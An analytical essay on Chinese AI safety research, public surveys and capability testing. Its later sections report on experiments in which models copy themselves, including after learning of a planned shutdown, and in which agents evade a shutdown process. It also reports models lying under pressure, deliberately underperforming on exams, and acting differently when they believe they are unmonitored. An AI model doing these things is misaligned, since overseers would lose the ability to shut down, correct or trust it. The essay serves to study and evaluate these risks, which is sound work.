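Research on robustness is older than research on value alignment. The National Natural Science Foundation, a major state funder, invited proposals on poisoned training data, backdoors and deceptive inputs in 2022 and 2023, and again in a 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) programme that also covered ten other subjects. It first accepted applications for projects on value alignment only around the start of 2024, with a budget of 3 million yuan. Robustness also suits researchers who do not want to speculate, because they can test whether an attack works. A team from Tsinghua and RealAI, the company where Zhang Bo is chief scientist, used altered images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

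Concordia AI counted few interpretability papers in 2024, even though the 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues, which warns about loss of control, begins its list of dangers with models that nobody can interpret. The count is low partly because it excludes papers on small models, which researchers often use to study interpretability because they are easier to take apart. In one paper that did qualify, a Peking University group found that it could read a language model's representation of beliefs from its internal activity.

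Both the number and the share of interpretability papers rose during 2024. Researchers looked for the neurons, layers and attention heads (the components that relate one part of a text to another) that make a model refuse harmful requests. Agents also became a popular topic, and 17 papers that year, roughly one in twelve, had "agent" in the title. This was more than a year before OpenClaw made agent safety a public concern. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* highlights recent work on agent security, the internal mechanisms of models and AI for science. The selection reflects what its editors found interesting and is not a ranking.

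### Why content security takes up so much effort

None of Concordia AI's research directions is devoted to content security, although content security is a large part of what Chinese companies call safety work. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued its first national document on the security of generative AI. It required developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of those samples had to comply. It also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as "long-term" risks, but set no concrete measures for them.

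A company that neglects content security may be unable to launch its product. Developers must register public chatbots and image generators. They had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Before registration, the company tests its model against a bank of questions, and regulators get access to the model to check the results. China Media Project examined sample questions that class advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Lee thinks companies worry more about breaking such rules than about dangerous abilities their models might acquire later, because they could lose future business over a violation.

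Developers can therefore spend heavily on content security without considering it the greatest danger from AI. A company may also do little about loss of control even though its chief executive fears it. The head of Baichuan Intelligence suggested such a fear in June 2024 when he compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction with that of nuclear bombs.

### The late arrival of biological risk

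Huang Tiejun and his colleagues wrote about loss of control in 2021, but Concordia AI found no Chinese policy advisers discussing AI and biological risk before October 2023. That month Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosecurity centre at Tianjin University, said that China needed to train people to manage the risks of combining AI with synthetic biology, which redesigns living organisms. In January 2024 a researcher at the Development Research Center, a think tank under China's cabinet, wrote about the dangers of both language models and biological design tools. A chatbot might help a novice follow known methods, while a design tool might help an expert create something new. CAICT also cited a UN advisory body's warnings about chemical and biological risks.

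Zhang Weiwen, whose field is biosecurity, made one of these early contributions, and the other two came from policy institutes. None came from the computer scientists who led the discussion of loss of control. But computer scientists were discussing the wider danger of weapons with foreign colleagues at the time. The declarations from the IDAIS meetings of October 2023 and March 2024 both covered terrorists' misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the second made help with weapons development a red line. Chinese and Western specialists held their first discussions devoted to AI and biosecurity in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched a forum in April, and INHR, which also organises unofficial dialogues, added biology to its meetings on AI.

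Chinese technical researchers focused first on chemistry. By spring 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China had written about the misuse of AI in science, especially chemistry, and built a set of test questions. Three papers from 2024, all with foreign co-authors, examined scientific misuse more broadly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, from late 2025, includes work on making protein models safe. Earlier biological work was probably scarce, because Concordia AI includes papers on models built for science and should have found it.

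Official attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has been uneven. TC260's first safety framework, in September 2024, covered biological misuse, and a CAICT report that month discussed all four risks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 WAIC reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned of all four at the conference. Yet *AI Safety in China* reports that a government white paper on arms control later that year mentioned only the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the internet regulator had drawn attention to biological risk and loss of control.

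### The 2021 survey on strong AI

Zeng Yi and his colleague Sun Kang conducted the earliest of these surveys between May and July 2021. They asked about "strong AI", which they defined as AGI and superintelligence together. They published the results, based on 1,032 valid responses, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). About 68% of respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% thought people should develop it anyway.

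If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents both wanted strong AI and considered it a threat to human existence. Respondents hoped it would raise productivity, do dangerous work and explore unknown fields. When Zeng and Sun asked an open question about the risks, respondents most often mentioned losing control, and many also mentioned unemployment and inequality. About 69% thought humans and strong AI could live in harmony. Zeng similarly warns of extinction but hopes for a machine that develops empathy.

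Despite its title, the survey was not mainly of AI experts.

| Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AI scholars | 14.15% |
| AI research and development staff | 14.73% |
| People in other natural sciences | 27.33% |
| Scholars in the humanities and social sciences | 5.33% |
| People in other professions | 38.47% |

The least enthusiastic group, with 64% in favour of developing strong AI, was also the smallest. It had only about 55 people, so a few different answers would have changed that figure noticeably.

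The sample included 63 experts with honours from BAAI or one of three professional societies. Of these, 72% saw an existential risk and 79% wanted strong AI developed. The share who saw an existential risk was higher than in the whole sample, but the difference is equivalent to about two of the 63 experts. Their forecasts of AI progress were cautious. Asked which animal autonomous AI could match by 2030, 21% chose the fruit fly and 16% the rat, while only about 5%, or three people, thought it could match humans.

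The survey did not show that Chinese experts opposed large language models, although this was later claimed. None of the published questions was about language models, and Zeng and Sun collected the answers more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Some experts did say that existing technology could not produce strong AI, for example because computer science still rests on mathematical logic, but this doubt applied to the whole field in 2021, not to language models in particular. Evidence of opposition to language models has to come from later statements, such as those by Zhu Songchun.

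The dates by which respondents expect strong AI are also commonly misunderstood. In *Survey*, their study of students in Beijing, Corvino and Li (2024) report that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's respondents expected strong AI only after 2120. But Zeng and Sun's figure of 89% is the total who chose any date, including "after 2120". The most popular answer was 2050. The mistake makes a fairly optimistic group look extremely sceptical, though it is easy to make because the original summary is confusingly worded.

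Zeng and Sun's team shared the questionnaire on WeChat, through their own feeds and groups of friends, so respondents were likely to be connected to the researchers or interested in the subject. Some may have shared Zeng's worries, while others came through BAAI, which was building some of China's largest models at the time, so it is hard to guess which way the sample leaned. The survey is good evidence that fear of strong AI and enthusiasm for it coexisted in Chinese technical circles before ChatGPT, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of Chinese AI scientists held either view.

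### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), a pair of online platforms, each open only to its own university's current students. Four-fifths of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% agreed that it could threaten the human race.

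Corvino and Li took most of their questions from American polls by organisations such as YouGov and Rethink Priorities, and compared the results.

| View | Chinese students | Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 58–61% (YouGov); 51% (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI does more good than harm | 80% | 35% (Ipsos) |
| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% (Rethink Priorities) |
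| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 82% (Harris-MITRE); 70% (Rethink Priorities); 55% (Monmouth) |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% (YouGov) |

The students were more optimistic than the Americans on most measures, but less relaxed about AI in their daily lives and at least as keen on regulation. They also favoured international cooperation, with 61% rejecting the statement that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. When Corvino and Li asked them to rank possible causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had given a similar ranking.

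The comparison is limited because it sets young people at two elite universities against American adults of all ages, most of whom answered about a year earlier, and because some of the questions differ. On the threat to humanity, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction and counted "somewhat likely" towards its 44%, while Corvino and Li asked about worry and reported the answers as agreement. American results on regulation ranged from 55% to 82%, which shows how much wording can matter even within one country. Monmouth's low figure was for a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, a more specific proposal than regulation in general.

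Political caution could also have affected the answers. The students were anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and their support for regulation and cooperation matches government policy. But when they ranked the dangers of AI, more of them put surveillance or loss of privacy first than any other risk. This suggests that at least some students were not just giving safe answers, although the question didn't say who would be watching.

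Optimism about AI was common among these students, as the gap between optimists and pessimists is too large to explain by wording alone. In 2022, Ipsos also found that 78% of its Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The student survey cannot establish what the rest of the country thinks, or that Chinese people fear extinction less than Americans do by any particular margin.

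### Why the surveys seem to disagree about danger

Zeng and Sun found that 68% of respondents saw an existential risk, while Corvino and Li found that only 17% saw a threat to the human race. In a March 2024 poll by the news outlet The Paper, 63% thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. These results are not enough to conclude that Chinese fears collapsed between 2021 and 2024 or that students are unusually calm.

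One person could give all three answers without contradiction, believing that a superintelligence would be dangerous if anyone built it, that AI might get out of control in some sense, and that none of this is worth worrying about today. The Paper did not explain what it meant by "loss of control", which in Chinese can refer to something as minor as a machine ignoring its instructions. Over two-thirds of its respondents were under 35, so the sample did not represent the population.

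The students' own rankings similarly depended on what they compared AI with. Existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes when they compared it with other dangers from AI, such as misinformation and inequality. But AI came last when they compared it with other causes of extinction. The two results could give readers opposite impressions of how worried the students were if quoted separately.

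The wording of proposals matters just as much. When Zeng's research centre surveyed Chinese respondents, about 27% supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and fewer than 6% supported pausing all research into large models. But 91% said that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Respondents to the last question weren't given a trade-off to consider, so we can learn little from the result about how much development people would give up for safety.

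In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared 60 people in China with 52 in Germany, chosen because they were easy to reach. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI's future, so on average only about 13 Chinese participants rated each scenario, which is far too few to tell which scenarios Chinese people fear most.

Across all the scenarios, the Chinese participants were more optimistic than the Germans. They also gave risk and benefit almost equal weight in their overall judgments, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Sindermann and others in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not differ in how much they feared it. Both findings are tentative, but they are a reason to think that people can be optimistic about AI and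 still fear it.

### Views of an intelligence explosion

In their 2021 paper, Huang Tiejun and his colleagues traced loss of control partly to an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself until people can no longer understand it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about such explosions in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

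Field and colleagues have little evidence about China. Participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but only one, a professor at a Chinese university, gave a detailed account. When the professor raised the subject on Weibo, people did not think an explosion was possible or thought it was years away. The professor added that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative.

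The professor did not share this scepticism, and predicted in the same interview that human researchers would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". European participants also described doubts in their own countries, and academics were generally more sceptical than employees of leading AI companies. All the companies that Field and colleagues classed as frontier developers were American, so the divide may be between Silicon Valley and everyone else rather than specific to China.

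Chinese public discussion has also changed since those interviews, as *Qiushi*'s warning of November 2026 suggests. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, their leaders could be enthusiastic about automating research without expecting it to produce something people cannot control. Zhipu's stated ambition for a "fully self-training" model is also meant for investors, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers generally believe.

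## Chinese tests for dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, testers give an AI system a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, in a controlled setting and record how often it succeeds. They might ask a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server or to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Related tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies under pressure or refuses a request for dangerous information. A model may be able to plan a cyberattack and still refuse every request for one, so it matters whether a test measures ability or tendency.

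Until late 2024, Chinese scientists who disagreed about loss of control argued mostly from predictions and from experiments done abroad. Then a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that ordinary AI systems had copied themselves without help. The team gave a success rate and described its set-up, so scientists could debate what a specific result meant and other researchers could repeat the experiment.

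### Fudan's self-replication studies

If an AI system can start working copies of itself on other machines, its operators can't stop it by switching off one computer. Scientists at the March 2024 IDAIS meeting had made self-copying without human approval a red line. OpenAI and Google had tested their leading models for related skills and reported little risk.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested whether weaker models that anyone can download could already replicate themselves. They used Llama 3.1 70B from the American company Meta and Qwen2.5 72B from Alibaba. The models had to be downloadable because a copy that still depends on its developer's servers is not independent. The researchers connected each model to "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and type commands into a computer. They told the system to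 replicate itself and then left it alone. A trial counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine. Neither refused the instruction in any trial. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible conflict between two programs and killed the process running its own model.

In the team's broader second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves to a separate target environment at least once in ten trials. The highest success rate was 70%. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.69 between success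 and scores on a general test of ability.

Each model had only ten trials. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 models with no successes may be able to replicate occasionally. The count of models that can replicate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

One objection is that a system that copies itself in a permissive test setting has not escaped. In the first study, the system had to start a copy on the machine it was already using. In the second, the researchers gave it the log-in details for a target environment with suitable hardware. It could read its own files, and nobody was defending the original environment or the target. A model escaping from a company's data centre would have to get its parameters past the company's security, find or pay for powerful chips, and avoid notice while moving a very large amount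 of data. The Fudan systems also had human approval, since the researchers had asked them to replicate.

Pan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They defined self-replication as copying to a device the system "has access to", and said they aimed to reveal the worst case. They also built two harder scenarios. In one, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. In the other, the target machine lacked some of the necessary software and storage. They report successes in both, which shows that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common. The shutdown scenario in the first study was a much weaker test, because the researchers had added code instructing the system to replicate when it received a shutdown signal.

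The comparison with OpenAI and Google is also less direct than the titles suggest. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies had failed to draw out their models' full abilities, and part of their evidence is that weaker models succeeded at Fudan. They may be right, but the companies tested different models on different tasks, such as setting up someone else's open-weight model on a rented machine. The weaker models may have succeeded because Fudan's task was easier.

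The studies show that copying a model is a routine computing job that many freely available models can do. The difficult parts of an escape are getting access and staying hidden, which depend as much on the security around a model as on the model itself.

### How Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models by risk

Unlike Fudan, which asked one question about many models, Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for a range of dangers and tries to say what a developer should do about each result. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) assessed 18 Chinese and foreign models available by 10 July 2025. Its method, which the laboratory had developed with Concordia AI, applies the AI-45° Law.

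The method uses that law's red and yellow lines to sort models into three zones. Here, a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to an unacceptable outcome.

| Zone | Meaning | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Manageable risk | Release as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use it |
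| Red | The model has crossed an intolerable threshold | Suspend development, release or both |

To place a model, the testers consider the setting in which it would operate, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. In one cyber test of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, they imagined an attacker with some knowledge who uses AI to work faster. They gave the model a computer with standard hacking tools and 40 professional-level puzzles, each hiding a piece of text on a vulnerable system. The model had one run at each puzzle and could submit up to three answers.

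The top-scoring model solved ten of the puzzles, or 25%. Shanghai AI Laboratory still kept it in the green zone for cyber offence, along with every other model it tested. The best available explanation is that nearly all the puzzles the models solved were ones that the fastest human competitors had finished in under 11 minutes, and that the models rarely recovered from a wrong start. Across all models, 83 of the 90 successful solutions came with the first answer submitted. The models would have helped an attacker do simple tasks quickly, but would not have provided expert help.

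The testers also gave R1 a safety score of 0.75, which is the share of puzzles it failed to solve. They plotted these scores against general ability, found that more capable models were less safe, and described an inherent trade-off between the two. Their measure makes that result almost inevitable, because a model that is better at coding and reasoning will usually solve more hacking puzzles, and the score ignores anything a developer does to stop criminals from using that skill. The chart shows that hacking ability grows with general ability, but it doesn't show that capable models have to be unsafe.

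No model reached the red zone for any risk. The testers were least certain about biological and chemical risks. They could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said a firmer verdict would require a more detailed study of the threats. They also found that newer models were scoring worse on safety for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between agents.

In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It reassessed five of the original seven risks, using newer models for most of the tests. It did not assign zones this time, so readers cannot tell whether the laboratory thinks any of the newer models has crossed a yellow line.

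| Risk | Zones in 2025 | A main result in version 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | All green | The best model scored 0.335 out of 1 |
| Persuasion | Mostly yellow | Models shifted another model's opinion in 82–99% of cases |
| Strategic deception | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty rose when 1% of added training data was flawed |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents accepted malicious code in 82–95% of cases |
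| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | 7 of 21 model versions moved themselves out of reach of a shutdown process |

The laboratory develops its own language models, called InternLM, but neither edition lists them among the models tested. Fudan's second study included three InternLM models.

### Cyber offence

The newer cyber test, PACEbench, was designed to be more realistic than a set of puzzles. It has 32 environments. In 17 of them, the model attacks one machine with a known flaw. Seven have several machines, usually including some secure ones, and five require the model to break into one machine and use it to reach another. The last three place a firewall in front of the target. The model gets five attempts at each of the 32 environments.

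Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.280, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 0.190. Claude solved 59% of the single-machine tasks but only 37% of the multi-machine tasks, because models wasted effort on secure machines or failed to find the vulnerable one. No model completed the longest chain of attacks.

Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the firewalls, but their results show one success out of three each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1. The overall scores add up only if those successes are included. Without them, Claude would score about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 about 0.21, barely ahead of Qwen3-Max. The mistake matters because a policymaker would remember a finding like "universally fail".

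They tested models available by the end of January 2026 and concluded that AI agents could not yet reason strategically across a complex network. Mythos and the Hugging Face incident made that conclusion outdated within six months of that cutoff.

The laboratory also tested a defence in which one AI agent attacks a system and another repairs whatever the first one breaks. After five rounds, the repairs had stopped 90% of the attacks without taking the service down. When the agents simply cooperated, up to 60% of cases ended with a broken service, because agents dealt with some flaws by disabling the feature that contained them.

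### Persuasion and deception

In 2025, persuasion was the risk for which most models were in the yellow zone, based on experiments in which they discussed nine controversial topics with people. For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues had ten newer models try to persuade other models instead. In one experiment, the persuader tried to reverse its target's opinion and succeeded in 82% to 99% of cases. In another, it tried to change a vote, and success rates ranged from 65% for GPT-5.2 to 94% for ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao had been the least successful at changing opinions, so persuasiveness does not seem to be a single skill.

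These rates probably depend as much on the targets as on the persuaders. Companies train chatbots to be agreeable, and Liu and colleagues blame a bias towards compliance. When they trained a small Qwen model to resist persuasion, using records of how people do so, the average shift in its opinions fell by 62%. Because the targets were chatbots, the high success rates are weak evidence about how easily AI could change a real election. They are more relevant to a company that lets AI agents negotiate with each other.

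In the 2025 tests for deception, testers first asked a model what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. About 83% did so. The testers also instructed models to deliberately score badly on an exam, and found that more capable models were better at it. This shows that a model could hide its abilities from an evaluator, but not that it would do so without being told to.

In version 1.5, Liu and colleagues studied where dishonesty comes from by giving four open-weight models extra training on ordinary instructions mixed with incorrect medical answers. The models became more likely to contradict their own beliefs on questions unrelated to medicine. Even with only 1% of the training examples incorrect, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points for a large Qwen model and 24 for a ByteDance model. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it.

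This is one of the laboratory's more useful findings for Chinese companies, many of which adapt open-weight models with their own data. The size of the effect is less certain, because the testers measured the rise against the original model rather than a version trained only on the clean examples. Some of the rise could come from the extra training itself.

### Uncontrolled AI research and self-replication

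Under the name "uncontrolled AI research", the laboratory tested in 2025 whether models behaved differently when they believed that nobody was monitoring them. Some advanced reasoning models did so to a moderate degree, but none crossed the yellow line. A green result here means that the models showed few signs of this kind of deception. It does not show how much they could speed up AI research, although the name suggests the runaway self-improvement that Huang Tiejun and his colleagues feared in 2021.

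Version 1.5 came closer to testing self-improvement by using agents that learn from experience. In 40 cases, Liu and colleagues gave an agent memories of past actions that had earned good feedback, then a new request. For example, an agent that had pleased customers with refunds might start to offer refunds that nobody had authorised. GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in none of the customer-service cases without the memories and in all of them with the memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely throughout. Each of the four fields apparently had only about ten cases, so small differences between models mean little, but a change from 0% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

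The agents also accepted third-party code containing a hidden attack in at least 82% of 371 cases. A reminder to be careful cut the rate from 95% to 3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro but only from 88% to 83% for Doubao. Most security engineers would call this a supply-chain problem rather than a loss of control, and it is urgent regardless of one's views on superintelligence.

The testers let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite their own instructions. When the testers gave one agent's revised instructions to four models, all four became slightly or considerably harder to trick, which was a better result than the testers had expected. Many popular posts on the site discussed security, which probably explains the improvement. A site with different posts could have had the opposite effect.

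The laboratory tested self-replication without directly ordering agents to replicate, which was the most criticised feature of the Fudan experiments. Its 2025 test asked agents to keep an online service running under heavy demand and checked whether they made more copies of themselves than they should. In version 1.5, the agent had to keep its service available while another process kept shutting copies down. Of 21 versions of older models, 18 started at least one extra copy. Seven set up a separate deployment that the shutdown process did not affect at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of trials.

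Liu and colleagues describe this as a survival strategy and an "escape", but the agent was also following instructions to take appropriate measures to keep the service available. A human engineer might well have moved the service in the same way. The agent could start a new copy from a ready-made package, and it had permission to use the machines. More worryingly, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash often started far more copies than it needed, yet moved itself to safety in only 20% of trials. That kind of waste could cause an expensive accident even if the agent isn't trying to survive.

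### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 and updates it regularly, because a single report goes out of date within months. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

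In each area, a model receives a Capability Score for its knowledge and abilities and a Safety Score for its safeguards or honesty. The Risk Index combines the two and is highest for models with high capability and low safety. A model with extensive knowledge of viruses could have a lower index than a less knowledgeable one if it refuses nearly every harmful question and the other answers them all. The index improves on the laboratory's cyber safety score, which does not account for safeguards.

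The first report found that the highest Risk Index recorded so far had risen in every area over the previous year, by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Each increase means that at least one model had exceeded the previous record, not that the typical model had become riskier. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three of the four areas, while those for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

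The underlying test results account for much of the rise. The top score on the set of hacking puzzles that R1 had attempted rose from 25% to 40%. Four models did better than human experts at finding errors in biological procedures, yet 35% of models refused fewer than half of the questions in one set on harmful biology. Models that reason step by step were much more capable than others but about equally safe, so their overall risk was higher.

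Later reports were more alarming. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is consistent with what happened with Mythos and Hugging Face, but it also came just after a second version of the platform launched on 19 July. A change in the tests or the formula could explain some of the rise, so it is unsafe to read the figures from 2025 and August 2026 as a single trend.

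The loss-of-control index is the hardest to interpret. It relies partly on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses. Dishonesty is a reasonable early warning sign, since a model that misreports its actions is harder to supervise. But an agent may be honest and still do something its operators did not want, and a chatbot may have no means of acting even if it is dishonest.

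The first report found open-weight models about as safe as closed models in most areas. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, whereas the user of a closed model normally has to find prompts that get around its refusals. An open-weight model is therefore easier to misuse than a closed model with the same Safety Score.

### Results without names

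Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory name the models when they publish test results. CAICT also tests Chinese models but mostly anonymises the results, so readers can learn that some models have a weakness but usually not which ones.

Keeping the models anonymous may make companies more willing to cooperate, because a bad result won't embarrass them, and CAICT can still tell each developer privately what to fix. But a hospital that wants to buy a safe model can't use the results to choose one, and outside researchers can't repeat a test on a model they can't identify. Readers also can't follow one company's progress from year to year. CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks as a priority, and named results would make it easier to judge whether that order still suits the newest Chinese models.

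A tester that names the models it tests may still have ties to their developers. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a set of guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. Such cooperation may give testers better information about a developer's safeguards, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. More testers would help, and some already exist. Zeng Yi's team, for instance, released its own set of tests in February 2026, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes.

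### From a test to a deployed system

A success in one of these tests is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a server once can do so under those conditions, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or more time. One Qwen3 model solved 5% of the laboratory's hacking puzzles with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it on. Liu and colleagues accept that a determined attacker might get a model to do more than they did.

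A model that succeeds in a test may not succeed in a product, because the company can add filters, monitor for suspicious accounts and restrict what an agent can access. A test of the underlying model misses much of this. A high score on biology questions doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot could make a pathogen, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. To find out, researchers would have to compare people working with and without AI, and the laboratory admits that it lacks full studies of this kind in some areas.

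A more fundamental problem is that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparison of monitored and unmonitored behaviour would not catch a model that recognised both conditions as parts of a test, because the model could behave well in both and receive a green result.

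Capable models also make the tests riskier. Pan and colleagues ran their first self-replication experiments on two computers joined by a local network, then moved to an isolated machine after a copy started working on the second computer. By the end of summer 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and Kimi K3's breach of a British sandbox, such precautions no longer looked sufficient.

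## Disagreements over remedies

Under Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, developers should suspend work on a model that reaches the red zone. Chinese scholars disagree about whether anyone should stop sooner, how much developers should spend on safety, and whether they should release model weights, which cannot be taken back. Even people who fear the same risk do not always favor the same remedy. Zhang Hongjiang, a founding chairman of BAAI, has said that AI may lead to human extinction, but he also sees a safety advantage in open models.

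### Who signed the open letters

Since 2023, three international texts have given Chinese scientists a chance to take a public position.

| Text | Request | Leading signatories in mainland China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi |
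| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng |

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories would not stop voluntarily. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* names two less prominent signatories, Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, and Chen Yongli, the founder of a start-up. Signatories had different reasons. Ngan's university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy. A signatory surnamed Cai thought AI would outgrow people within a couple of years. Another, surnamed Zhang, disagreed with parts of the letter but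 wanted large companies to coordinate their work.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* proposes no policy, so signing it did not commit anyone to a pause. TechNode (2023) counted three Chinese experts among the first signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng. The published list also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, who may have signed later.

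The *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute, goes much further. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories, and the institute's newsletter lists Yao and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai. Zhang Peng's signature is the most surprising, because his company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The institute checked eight leading AI companies for its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) and found that he was the only corporate leader who had signed, and that no one from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had.

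Zhang Peng may believe that a self-training model would still fall well short of superintelligence, or he may accept a prohibition as long as it also binds his competitors. The statement is vague enough to allow either view. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, told reporters that the "prohibition" it calls for was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder. The statement also does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

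### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

In mid-2025 an interviewer asked Huang whether advancing AI's capabilities contradicted making it safe. The Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾 (*maodun*), literally means "spear-shield". Huang replied that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it might be too sharp. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he preferred speeding up defences to slowing capabilities. In the same interview he credited the 2023 letter with delaying GPT-5. The essay argues that this is implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime and probably held back the GPT-5 name to avoid disappointing people with a small improvement.

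Huang's two positions conflict less than they appear to. The pause letter asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which would amount to building shields. Someone who thought in 2023 that hardly any shields existed could have signed it, then decided two years later that building them was the best use of effort. Huang evidently did not regret signing, since he believed the letter had worked.

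But Huang has not offered this explanation, and according to the essay, a pause at least interrupts work on capabilities. According to the letter, developers should also build powerful AI systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That rule would require developers to hold back sufficiently powerful systems until safety measures were ready. Huang probably still wants safety work to catch up with capabilities but no longer thinks slowing development is the way to achieve this.

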